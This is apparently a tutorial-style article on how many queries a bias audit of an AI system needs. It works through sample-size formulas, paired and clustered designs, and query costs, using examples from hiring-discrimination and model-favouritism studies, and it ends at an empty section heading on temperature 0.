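# Sequential testing and the number of queries an audit needs to detect subtle bias

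## What does an audit query measure, and what counts as subtle bias?

A bias audit tests whether an AI system treats some people, companies or options better than others for reasons that should make no difference. Gao, Jiang and Yan note in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) that New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes software for screening job applicants, must face a class action alleging discrimination by its algorithms. The auditor is often an outsider who cannot see the system's code or training data but can still send it cases and count the answers.

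A lopsided count may result from bias or luck, and a smaller bias takes more cases to distinguish from luck. In sequential testing, a branch of statistics that Abraham Wald founded in the 1940s, an auditor examines the data as they arrive and stops once there is enough evidence. This can make an audit much cheaper when the auditor pays for each case.

### Gaps between groups and excess choices

A query is one request to the audited system together with its answer. The auditor writes requests that differ only in the feature of interest, so any systematic difference in the answers must be caused by that feature. Economists used this method long before AI systems were audited. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago and reported in 2004 that those with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

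Gao and colleagues ran the same experiment on fourteen large language models, the text-generating programs behind services such as ChatGPT. Each model played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to one candidate at a time. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) applies the same method to companies, countries and politicians, swapping their names in sentences that already contain all the evidence needed for the right answer. For example, if a sentence describes a government whose funding claims were discredited, the right answer is that the government lacks credibility, whichever country is named.

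In the hiring audit, each candidate gets a separate verdict, and the audit measures the gap, in percentage points, between the rates at which two groups get the good outcome. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, the rate of yes answers was 2.12 points higher for candidates with White-sounding names than for those with Black-sounding names. Out of 24,024 pairs, only the candidate with the White-sounding name got a yes in 953, and only the candidate with the Black-sounding name got one in 443. Both candidates got the same answer in the other 94% of pairs.

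Other audits force a choice, so that one party's gain is the other's loss. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave a model a user's request and the listings of two software tools, and the model had to call exactly one. Wang reports part of that work in "points above 50", meaning the percentage of trials that went to the favoured tool minus 50. This is half the gap between the two options. If a model picks company A's offer 52% of the time and company B's 48%, A is 2 points above an even split but 4 points ahead of B. Two audit reports can therefore give different numbers for the same behaviour, so a reader has to check which measure each one uses.

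The running example is a forced choice of this kind. A model receives two equally good offers, one from company A and one from company B, and picks one. The auditor shuffles the order for every query because position alone can outweigh everything else. In Wang's study, two small OpenAI models choosing between identical listings picked the first-listed tool about 72 percentage points more often than the other. Every query uses a new pair of offers, and the answers are independent. A neutral model picks A's offer 50% of the time, and the biased model picks it 52% of the time.

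### The terms of the test

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test and compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption. The null hypothesis is the statement the auditor tries to refute, which in the running example is "the model picks company A half of the time". The auditor assumes it is true unless the data are hard to reconcile with it, so the burden of proof is on the auditor.

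The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. The lower it is, the harder the result is to reconcile with the null hypothesis. If an auditor sends 100 queries and the model picks A 52 times, the p-value is 0.38, because a neutral model would pick A 52 or more times in 38% of such audits. That result is unremarkable. If the model picks A 59 times, the p-value is 0.044.

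Before the first query, the auditor sets a ceiling on the false positive rate, or alpha, which is the probability that the audit reports bias when the null hypothesis is true. The usual ceiling is 0.05. With 100 queries, this means the audit reports bias if the model picks A 59 or more times. A threshold of 58 would be too low, since a neutral model would reach it in 6.7% of audits. The test is one-sided because the auditor suspects favouritism towards A, so only an excess of picks for A counts as evidence. An auditor who would also report favouritism towards B has to split the 5% between both directions and needs more data.

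Power is the probability that an audit reports bias when a bias of a stated size exists. In an audit of 100 queries, the model that picks A 52% of the time reaches the threshold of 59 only about one time in ten, so the audit's power to detect that bias is roughly 0.10. About nine such audits in ten would not report bias, and a careless reader would take that as evidence that the model is unbiased. Cen and Alur warn against this reading, because failing to reject the null hypothesis does not confirm it. The running example uses a power of 0.80, the conventional target, and an alpha of 0.05.

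So far the null hypothesis has been perfect neutrality, but a regulator may not require that. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes a credit approval system where the rules allow approval rates to differ between two groups by up to a maximum amount, called the tolerance. With a tolerance of 3 percentage points, a lender that approves 61% of one group and 59% of the other complies, and the null hypothesis becomes "the gap is at most 3 points". (Cen and Alur instead use "tolerance" for the allowable false positive rate.) In the running example the tolerance is zero.

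### Why the number of queries has a ceiling

The query budget is the largest number of queries the auditor can send. If it is 1,000 and the biased model picks A in 520 of them, the p-value is about 0.11, which is too high for the auditor to report bias, although the bias is real. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) gives 1,000 calls as an example of a budget, and lists cost, rate limits and the European duty to process no more personal data than necessary as reasons why auditors cannot just send more queries.

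How much the price matters depends on the task. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so a 1,000-token query with a 200-token answer costs 1.6 cents. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits* page, a customer on the Start tier can spend at most $500 a month, which buys about 31,000 such queries. The limits on tokens per minute allow that many in just over an hour. Cheaper systems cost almost nothing to query. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), a test of whether resellers deliver the model they advertise, 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

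Each observation costs more in agentic work, where the model uses tools and takes many steps on its own, and the auditor gets only one observation, or a handful, from a long run. At the same list prices, without discounts for repeated text, a run that reads 500,000 tokens and writes 50,000 costs $6, so the $500 pays for 83 runs.

Someone must also turn the answers into data. A "yes" needs no interpretation, but a page of code or advice does, and human readers are slower and more expensive than the model. Automatic scoring still requires human work, because someone must check the scores against human judgement. Finally, a provider that opens a system to an auditor can cap the number of queries in the terms of access, in which case the auditor cannot buy more.

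### How large favouritism can be

Some favouritism is so strong that none of these limits matters. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, built VIBench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that measures whether models that write code favour their own provider's services. It has 20 scenarios, such as storing files or passing messages between programs, in which several large providers sell comparable services. The model writes a program, and keyword rules detect whose service the program calls. Two of the researchers labelled 400 outputs by hand to check those rules, and disagreed with each other on 27.

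This design has no natural baseline such as 50%, because Google's services may be popular with every model, including those Google didn't make. The study therefore compares ten models that have ties to a provider with three controls that have none, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, chose Google in 47.0% of its programs. The controls did so in 32.0%, 33.7% and 18.9%, an average of 28.2%, so the excess for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 18.8 percentage points. These figures come from the direct setting, where each model wrote 1,200 programs, each in response to a single prompt. In the agentic setting, each model built 200 projects of ten files, and the excess for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose to 39.2 points.

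| Model | Provider it may favour | Excess in direct generation, points (95% interval) | Excess in agentic work, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 (+13.9 to +23.5) | +39.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 (+8.5 to +16.1) | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft/OpenAI | +7.9 (+4.5 to +11.4) | +18.2 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 (+1.6 to +4.6) | not run |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 (+1.9 to +4.1) | +2.4 |
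| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 (+1.4 to +3.8) | not run |
| GPT-5.4 | Microsoft/OpenAI | +0.5 (−2.8 to +3.8) | +6.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 (−0.4 to +0.6) | +3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 (−8.5 to −0.4) | +16.3 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 (−17.3 to −10.3) | not run |

The figures depend on which controls are used, because the controls differ considerably from one another. With other selections from the same three, the direct excess for Gemini 2.5 Flash ranges from 13.3 to 28.1 points, which is large in every case. Catal and colleagues measure which services end up in the code and decline to infer intent from it. The result for Nova-2 Lite supports that caution, since it used its own maker's services far less than the controls did.

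The row for GPT-5.4 shows why a small bias is hard to detect. The interval in brackets gives the range of values compatible with the data, and after 1,200 programs it still includes both no favouritism and an excess of 3 points. The IBM models have equally small effects but much narrower intervals, because the controls chose IBM in at most 0.4% of their programs, which makes a few extra picks easier to distinguish from chance. Chance variation is greatest near an even split, as in the running example.

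From here on, subtle bias means a bias of one to a few percentage points. Many published findings on hiring fall in this range. In the models released since 2024, Gao and colleagues found either no clear gap or a gap of 0.4 to 3.0 points in favour of Black-sounding names. They modelled their study on a field experiment at 108 of the largest American firms, which had found that human recruiters favoured White-sounding names by 1.6 points. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024), the acceptance rates of the best- and worst-treated groups differed by 1.6 to 3.8 points, depending on the model.

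A bias of a few percentage points can still do harm. The 2024 study points out that small disadvantages add up when an applicant passes through a series of slightly biased decisions. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, add that a model repeats the same bias identically across hundreds of millions of instances, whereas human prejudices vary. They tested whether models go easy on scandals that involve their makers, and found strong evidence of this for models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI. Establishing this took 206 news stories, 25 ways of asking and 21 models, and they conclude that nobody could detect such behaviour in normal use. Similarly, no single customer could notice that the model in the running example picks company A 52% of the time, yet over a million purchases it sends A 20,000 more orders than an even split would.

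Small effects are also easy to miss. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran that swapped names in applications for jobs, loans and medical care. None of its 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and whether the model rated or ranked applicants made about as much difference as the names did. Such a result may mean that the models are fair or that the audit was too small to detect their bias. The number of queries needed grows steeply as the bias shrinks. In a forced choice, detecting an excess of 18.8 points with a power of 0.80 takes a little over 40 queries, while detecting the 2 points of the running example takes almost 3,900. The next section derives the formula for these numbers.

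## How many queries does an audit of fixed size need?

In the simplest kind of audit, the auditor chooses the number of queries in advance, sends them all, and only then looks at the result. That number depends on the false positive rate, the power, the size of the bias to detect, and how much the answers vary by chance.

### One rate against a known standard

A neutral model picks company A's offer half the time in the long run, but the share in any one audit will differ somewhat from 50%. The typical difference is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the model's true rate of picking A's offer and n is the number of queries. For a neutral model, the standard error is 5 percentage points after 100 queries and 0.5 points after 10,000.

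The auditor has to place the threshold for reporting bias somewhere between 50% and 52%. A neutral model should reach it in at most 5% of audits. Since the results of repeated audits follow a bell curve (the normal distribution), the threshold must lie 1.645 standard errors above 50%. A model that picks A 52% of the time should reach it in 80% of audits, which puts the threshold 0.842 standard errors below 52%. With few queries the standard errors are too large to satisfy both conditions. The required sample size is the number of queries at which the two distances add up to exactly the 2 points between 50% and 52%. Solving for n gives:

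n = [ (zα √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + zβ √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

Here p₀ is the rate under the null hypothesis (0.50) and p₁ is the rate the auditor wants to detect (0.52). An alpha of 0.05 gives zα = 1.645, and a power of 0.80 gives zβ = 0.842. The numerator is 1.243. Dividing it by 0.02 gives 62.15, and squaring that gives about 3,862 queries. The auditor reports bias if the model picks A at least 1,983 times, which is 51.3% of the total.

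The formula is much older than AI audits. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, uses it to calculate how many products a factory must inspect to detect a rise in its defect rate from 10% to 20%. The answer is 102, or 112 after correcting for the use of a smooth bell curve to approximate whole-number counts. The correction adds 1/(p₁ − p₀) to the sample size, which is a negligible 50 queries in the running example.

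The size of the bias matters far more. The table uses the previous section's prices of 1.6 cents for a short query and $6 for a long agentic run.

| Rate at which the model picks A | Queries needed | Cost as short queries | Cost as agentic runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | $10 | $3,702 |
| 52% | 3,862 | $62 | $23,172 |
| 51% | 15,455 | $247 | $92,730 |

Halving the excess an audit must detect, from 2 points to 1, quadruples the number of queries it needs, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of queries, n. Near an even split, n is roughly 1.55 divided by the square of the excess, with the excess written as a fraction (0.02 for 2 points).

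Stricter error rates increase the number of queries by less than that. In the running example, raising the power from 0.80 to 0.90 increases the number from 3,862 to 5,349, while lowering alpha alone from 0.05 to 0.01 increases it to 6,270. A two-sided test, with 2.5% on each side, raises zα to 1.960 and the number of queries to 4,904, which is 27% more than the original 3,862.

### Two groups with unknown rates

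In a forced choice between equal offers, the auditor knows what a neutral model would do. An audit of hiring or lending has no such standard, because nobody knows in advance what share of candidates an unbiased system would accept. The auditor must estimate a rate for each group and compare them. For two independent groups of equal size, the number of queries per group is:

n = (zα + zβ)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

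If the system accepts 50% of one group and 52% of the other, the auditor needs about 7,722 queries per group, or 15,444 in total. That is four times the number for the forced choice, although both audits look for a 2-point effect. Chance affects the measured rates of both groups, so the auditor needs twice as many queries in each group, and there are two groups. A two-sided test requires about 9,800 queries per group.

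The number of queries depends considerably on the base rate, meaning how often the system gives the good outcome. The term p(1 − p) is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%, so detecting a difference between 10% and 12% takes about 3,020 queries per group, well under half the number for 50% and 52%. But the difference between 10% and 12% is much larger in proportion. If the bias raises a group's chances by 4% in relative terms, as it does from 50% to 52%, then a base rate of 10% rises by only 0.4 points, and the audit needs about 70,800 queries per group. Rare outcomes therefore reduce the number of queries if the auditor wants to detect a fixed gap in percentage points, but increase it if the auditor wants to detect a fixed proportional gap.

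*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general formula, which allows for a tolerance and for groups of unequal size. With a tolerance, the denominator becomes the square of the difference between the gap and the tolerance. A regulator who accepts a gap of 1 point and wants to detect a gap of 2 points therefore needs about 30,900 queries per group, as many as it takes to detect a 1-point gap with no tolerance.

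Unequal groups require more cases in total when the two rates are similar. If only a tenth of the cases come from the group with the 50% rate, the total rises from 15,444 to about 42,900. With fewer than about 3,860 cases from the smaller group, no number from the larger group would be enough, because the smaller group's rate would remain too uncertain. This matters mostly for auditors who rely on real records rather than writing their own test cases. According to Singh and colleagues, the best split is in proportion to the standard deviation of the outcome in each group, √(p(1 − p)). For rates of 50% and 52%, that is almost half and half.

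The worked example is a model that predicts from American census survey data whether a person earns more than $50,000. It predicted a high income for 44% of White people and 35% of Black people, and detecting a gap of that size takes 855 cases. (The calculation uses the two-sided value of 1.960 although the hypothesis is one-sided. With the one-sided value of 1.645, the number would be about a fifth lower.) Among people who did have high incomes, the model was correct for 79% of White people and 68% of Black people. This gap is larger, at 11 points, but detecting it takes more cases, 1,379, because the comparison excludes everyone with a low income. An auditor comparing error rates rather than decisions should expect to need more cases for this reason.

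### What a given budget can detect

Often the budget is fixed and the auditor wants to know how small a bias it can detect. Solving the formula for the excess gives the smallest excess that the audit will detect with the chosen power, called the minimum detectable effect. Near an even split with a power of 0.80, it is about 1.24/√n. An audit of 1,000 queries can detect an excess of 3.9 points. The 31,000 short queries that $500 buys can detect 0.7 points, but if the auditor spends the $500 on 83 agentic runs, the model has to pick A about 64% of the time for the audit to detect the bias reliably.

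Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) published this calculation for their own audit in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They changed one attribute at a time, such as the applicant's religion, in applications for jobs, loans and university places, and compared the decisions of seven language models. The smallest gap they could detect was 8.9 points with 200 pairs of applications, 6.3 with 400, 4.4 with 800 and 3.1 with 1,600. Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the detectable gap, consistent with the inverse-square law.

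Those figures are for a single test at an alpha of 0.05. Arcuschin and colleagues typically tested 30 to 190 attributes per model and required stronger evidence for each, which raised the detectable gap to 4 or 5 points at their usual final sample of 1,000 to 2,000 pairs. The median bias they reported was 3.1 points, below that gap. An audit can find biases this small when random variation makes them look larger in the sample, but it will miss many others of the same size, so these models probably have more small biases than the audit found.

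### Null results from small audits

The strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on the size of the audit. Suppose the auditor initially thinks the model is equally likely to be neutral or to pick A 52% of the time. With 100 queries, the result is clean, meaning no bias is reported, in 96% of audits of a neutral model and 90% of audits of the biased one. Because these rates are so close, a clean result lowers the probability of bias only from 50% to 49%.

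| Queries | Smallest excess detectable with a power of 0.80, points | Power to detect an excess of 2 points | Probability of bias after a clean result, if it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.3 | 0.10 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.34 | 41% |
| 3,862 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 0.99 | 1% |

Many published audits are at the upper end of this table. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) reviewed studies in which researchers repeatedly asked a model the same question to see which brands it recommends. The studies used 5 to 40 repetitions, a number chosen by budget or intuition. In simulations of an audit with one model and one question, five repetitions in each of two conditions gave a power of only 0.15 to 0.19, even for a conventionally large effect. A power of 0.80 took 15 to 25 repetitions. The paper calls for some caution because the reviewed studies all come from Żatuchin's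 research group, a company affiliated with the author sells a product based on the method, and the second version withdraws several results that turned out to come from synthetic data. The power figures above come from new simulations in the corrected version.

After an audit, the interval around the estimate is more useful than a statement about significance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested whether the forecasting errors of language models have spread to human forecasters on Metaculus. With 179 questions, the study could detect a coefficient of 0.063. It observed 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.027 to +0.073, so the data are compatible with no effect and with one above 0.063. The paper puts the power at the observed effect at 23% and suggests that about 500 questions would raise it to 80%. That looks too low, since the inverse-square law and the paper's reported standard error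 give about 1,300.

Unequal sample sizes can also create a false contrast between two results. *PowerBench* (2026), a benchmark of bias in how language models handle requests that would shift power, compares 576 such prompts with 192 control prompts. It lists as a limitation that an effect of the same size can be significant in the larger set but not in the smaller one. With a third of the prompts, the smallest detectable effect is about 1.7 times as large. When only one result is significant, a reader should compare the two estimates before concluding that the model behaves differently on the two sets.

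*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), a paper on detecting bias in a model's internal activity, advises auditors to choose the smallest effect of interest before they start. If the audit was too small to detect that effect, they should report a null result as underpowered. The advice applies equally to audits that count answers.

### Choosing the gap to plan for

The formula needs a value for p₁, and it is a mistake to take that value from a small pilot. If the model in the running example picks A 52% of the time, a pilot of 100 queries will produce 50 or fewer picks for A in 38% of cases, and the auditor may well drop the matter. In another 31% of cases, it will produce 55 or more. An auditor who uses 55% as p₁ will plan an audit of 617 queries, believing that its power is 0.80, when its power to detect the real bias is 0.24.

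Auditors tend to go ahead after an encouraging pilot and give up after a discouraging one, so the audits that take place rest disproportionately on exaggerated gaps. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (2025) illustrates how much an audit's planned size depends on the pilot. It uses estimates from an experiment on racial discrimination in access to justice to calculate that a future audit with 768 participants would have a 0.89 probability of detecting a gender effect of 10.4 points. The calculation explicitly assumes that the effects will be as large as before. If the true effect were half that size, the same audit would miss it more often than not.

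A pilot is still useful for estimating the base rate, which affects the sample size much less than the gap does. If the true acceptance rate is 50% and the pilot estimate is 40%, the planned sample will be only about 4% too small. Singh and colleagues recommend small pilots for this purpose, though they warn that adapting the main study to the pilot can bias the final estimate unless the auditor pools the data from both studies.

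The gap should be the smallest one that would matter. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) followed this approach. Its pilot measured how far a conversation with a language model usually moved people's opinions. The researchers then chose to detect a reduction of a quarter in that movement, which led to a target of 500 people per condition. They admit they have no scientific justification for choosing a quarter. Some such judgement is unavoidable, but it can at least be based on consequences. If a shopping assistant handles a million purchases and the auditor considers 10,000 diverted orders serious, the excess to plan for is 1 percentage point and the audit needs 15,455 queries.

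Sizing an audit to detect whatever gap the data happen to show can also make it impractically large. In the income example, one measure of accuracy differed between the groups by 0.3 points, and Singh and colleagues calculate that detecting this would take 846,671 cases. Few auditors would want to test that many cases to find so small a difference.

### Average bias and the bias of one company

The number of queries an audit needs depends on whom the auditor wants to judge, as the largest study of hiring discrimination in the United States shows. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 invented applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. They aimed for 125 entry-level vacancies per company, each in a different county, and eight applications per vacancy, four with distinctively White names and four with distinctively Black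 ones. They measured whether the employer tried to contact the applicant within 30 days.

Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names, an estimated gap of 2.1 percentage points. (Gao and colleagues give it as 1.6.) At these contact rates, the formula for two independent groups requires about 5,100 applications per group to detect the average gap. Kline and colleagues had nearly 42,000 per group, and the standard error of their estimate was only 0.17 points, so chance is not a realistic explanation for the average gap.

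Judging a single company is much harder. Each received at most 1,000 applications, but the formula requires roughly 10,200 to detect a gap of 2.1 points. Sending that many to all 108 companies would take about 1.1 million applications. The true gaps vary across companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so bias is easier to detect at some than at others. A company with a gap of 4 points, one standard deviation above the average, would need about 2,800 applications.

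The experiment did somewhat better than these figures suggest, because every vacancy received applications with both kinds of name, which removes some of the chance variation. Even so, the standard errors for the companies that Kline and colleagues singled out ranged from 1.4 to 2.5 points. With a standard error of 2 points, the power to detect a gap of average size is about 0.28.

They identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a procedure that is likely to make about one false accusation among the 23. The measured gaps at these companies ranged from 2.8 to 9.5 points, all above the average. But they estimate that at least 61% of the 108 companies, or about 66, discriminate. The procedure therefore missed most of the companies that discriminate, and a company's absence from the list is no evidence that it treats applicants equally.

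The measured gaps of the 23 companies are probably too high as well, for the same reason that an encouraging pilot overestimates the gap. One clothing retailer had a measured gap of 7.3 points, but Kline and colleagues' best estimate was 4.5 after they accounted for noise in the measurement and the distribution of gaps across companies. A follow-up audit planned for a gap of 7.3 points would be less than half as large as it should be for a gap of 4.5.

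In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2024) named 97 of the employers and graded them instead of ranking them individually. They placed one company above another only if they were at least 80% confident of the order. At that threshold, the data on race supported only three grades unless they also took each company's industry into account.

With even fewer observations, only extreme behaviour stands out. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2020) estimate that judging individual vacancies from ten applications each would catch only 7 to 10% of those where discrimination occurs, while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2% of the others. A regulator who wants a short list of strong suspects may find that acceptable, but the test could not show that the unflagged vacancies are free of discrimination.

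A language model is easier to examine closely than an employer, because an employer has a limited number of vacancies. Judging one company on a gap of 2.1 points takes 10,200 applications. The same number of short queries to a model would cost about $164, and would be enough to judge it on a gap of that size provided that each answer adds as much new information as the last.

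## How does the design of the queries change the number needed?

The sample size formulas give the number of independent answers needed. Two answers are independent if knowing one does not help to predict the other. An auditor who asks a model the same question ten times and gets nearly the same answer each time has little more evidence than after asking once. But similarity between queries can also help, because when two requests differ only in a name, the effects of everything they share cancel out when their answers are compared.

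### Pairs that differ in one detail

Suppose an auditor sends one set of résumés with White-sounding names and a different set with Black-sounding names. One group may get stronger résumés by luck. Pairing removes this source of error. The auditor sends each résumé twice, changing only the name, so the résumé's strength affects both answers and cancels out of the difference between them.

When the answers are yes or no, a pair shows which name the model favours only if the two candidates get different answers. McNemar's test (1947) therefore discards pairs with matching answers. If the names make no difference, each remaining pair is equally likely to favour either candidate, so the auditor can compare the results with a known standard of 50%, as in a forced choice. In the hiring audit of GPT-3.5-turbo, 68% of the pairs with different answers favoured the White-sounding name.

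The number of pairs an audit needs depends on how often they disagree:

n = (zα + zβ)² × (d − g²) / g²

Here d is the share of pairs that disagree and g is the gap to detect. The table applies this to the previous section's example of two groups with acceptance rates of 50% and 52%.

| Share of pairs that disagree | Pairs needed | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the two answers are unrelated) | 7,722 | 15,444 |
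| 20% | 3,085 | 6,170 |
| 5.8% (as for GPT-3.5-turbo) | 890 | 1,780 |

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) used real data from 40 comparisons between language models that had answered the same test questions. Pairing the answers reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. The factor is roughly 1/(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two answers in a pair. One model's answers to two requests that differ only in a name are usually more correlated than two models' answers to the same question, so pairing can reduce the number of queries by a larger factor in an audit.

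Kotawala also warns that many common sample size calculators are built for unpaired groups, and that multiplying their output by 1 − r can give too few pairs. For rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation (r) of 0.3, the right number is 1,028 pairs, but three of the five tools and formulas he tried give 515 after this adjustment.

The forced choice between companies A and B already compares both offers in one prompt, but their order still matters. In *Advertising to Agents*, two small models picked the first-listed tool 86% of the time, a 72-point preference over the second. Shuffling the offers prevents this preference from favouring either company, but it leaves a lot of random variation in the count. An auditor can reduce that variation by listing A first in exactly half of the queries and analysing the two orders separately. Within each order, the choices of a model with this preference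 are much more predictable than a coin toss, so the audit needs about 1,860 queries instead of 3,862, assuming that the bias towards A is 2 points in both orders.

### Repeated answers to the same prompt

Suppose the auditor writes fewer prompts and sends each one several times. Some detail in the offers may make the model lean towards A in one prompt, and it will lean the same way each time it gets that prompt. The correlation between two answers to the same prompt, ρ, measures how strongly the model's choice depends on the prompt. If the model picks A half the time overall, a ρ of 0.3 means that its rate of picking A on any one prompt typically differs from 50% by about 27 points.

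The average of m independent answers has a variance of σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of one answer. When the answers are correlated, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of answers adds a covariance of ρσ², and the variance of the average becomes:

σ²/m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which Leslie Kish introduced for surveys that interview several people in the same neighbourhood. Here, m answers to one prompt give as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent answers, which is the effective sample size. With ten answers per prompt and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7 and the effective sample size is 2.7. The audit in the running example then needs 3,862 × 3.7, or about 14,290 queries, spread over 1,429 prompts.

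Repeating prompts more often cannot make up for having too few of them. As the number of repetitions per prompt (m) grows, the effective sample size per prompt approaches 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here, so the auditor would need about 1,160 different prompts even with unlimited repetition.

An auditor who ignores the correlation between answers to the same prompt will report bias too often when there is none. If the auditor sends 386 prompts ten times each and treats the 3,860 answers as independent, the true standard error is 1.9 times the calculated one. The auditor will then report bias in about 20% of cases where the model has no overall preference, instead of 5%.

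Recent measurements of ρ are well above 0.3 in some tasks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times per prompt style. On average, the models either solved or failed a problem all five times in 80% of cases. The median correlation was 0.74, and intervals that treated all runs as independent were about half as wide as they should have been. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per item. On the balanced half of their test, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

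Auditors often fill one template with different details, which can make the prompts correlated even though they aren't identical. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect on school mathematics problems. A model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points from one draw to the next when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants each of ten templates. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

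Answers can also be correlated because they share the same instruction wording. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, asked models to play shoppers and say whether they would buy a product. They split 50 phrasings of the same request for sneakers into two halves, so that there was no true difference to find. Standard tests with a nominal false positive rate of 5% found a difference between the halves more than 80% of the time in some set-ups. A particular phrasing moved many simulated shoppers in the same direction, so adding shoppers made the results look more certain without making them more accurate. Their solution is to average the answers for each phrasing and treat the phrasings as the independent observations.

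In the running example, if all 3,862 queries contain different offers but the same instruction, the answers are correlated because they share that instruction. Suppose different instructions shift the model's preference only slightly, so that ρ is 0.01. With 3,862 answers to one instruction, the design effect is almost 40, so the audit provides as much information about the model's behaviour across instructions as about 98 independent answers would. It is still a sound audit of that one instruction, and the auditor should report that the result is limited to it.

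Standard software can correct for such groups, or clusters, by calculating clustered standard errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that these were three times as large as the uncorrected errors on one reading test with many questions about each passage. The correction works poorly with few clusters, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50. When an audit has only a handful of templates, Qiu recommends estimating ρ from a pilot or earlier results instead. In the mathematics example, this brought the share of intervals containing the true score back to 93–98%.

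In a paired audit, ρ is the correlation between paired differences in the same cluster. It is often much smaller because pairing removes the shared difficulty, but large clusters can still raise the number of queries needed. Kotawala grouped the questions of a large knowledge test by subject and found a median correlation of only 0.001 between the paired differences. With about 859 questions per subject, this raised the number needed by a factor of 1.88.

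### When to write a new prompt and when to repeat an old one

If new prompts take no extra effort to write, the auditor should send each one once, because a second answer to an old prompt is never more informative than the first answer to a new one. In Helm and Priebe's experiment, 20 phrasings with five repetitions had more power than five phrasings with 20 repetitions for nearly every model. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate how appropriate a learner's language is, reports a projected reliability of 0.84 for four wordings used once each and 0.78 for one wording used five times.

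Prompts do cost something if a person has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of repetitions, which in terms of ρ is:

m = √[ (1 − ρ)/ρ × (cost of a new prompt)/(cost of a query) ]

Suppose ρ is 0.3, a new prompt costs 50 cents in labor and each query costs 1.6 cents. It is then best to send each prompt eight or nine times. Sending 3,862 prompts once each would cost about $1,990, while sending 1,459 prompts nine times each would give the same precision for about $940. If each query is an agentic run costing $6, the same formula gives a number below one, so the auditor should send each prompt only once.

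Repeating some prompts also lets the auditor estimate ρ, which is impossible with one answer per prompt. Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot of two or three runs per problem, then using most of the budget for new problems.

Repeating prompts is more worthwhile when the set of prompts is fixed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (a different Wang from *Advertising to Agents*), compared pairs of models on many standard tests and found that, after pairing, the randomness of the answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. On a test of 164 programming questions, a model scoring 50% needed a lead of 11 percentage points for a significant result without pairing. Pairing reduced the required lead to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well reduced it to between 2 and 4. This is compatible with the formula above, because pairing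 removes much of what repeated answers have in common, so ρ is lower for the differences and each repetition adds more information.

### What temperature 0 changes

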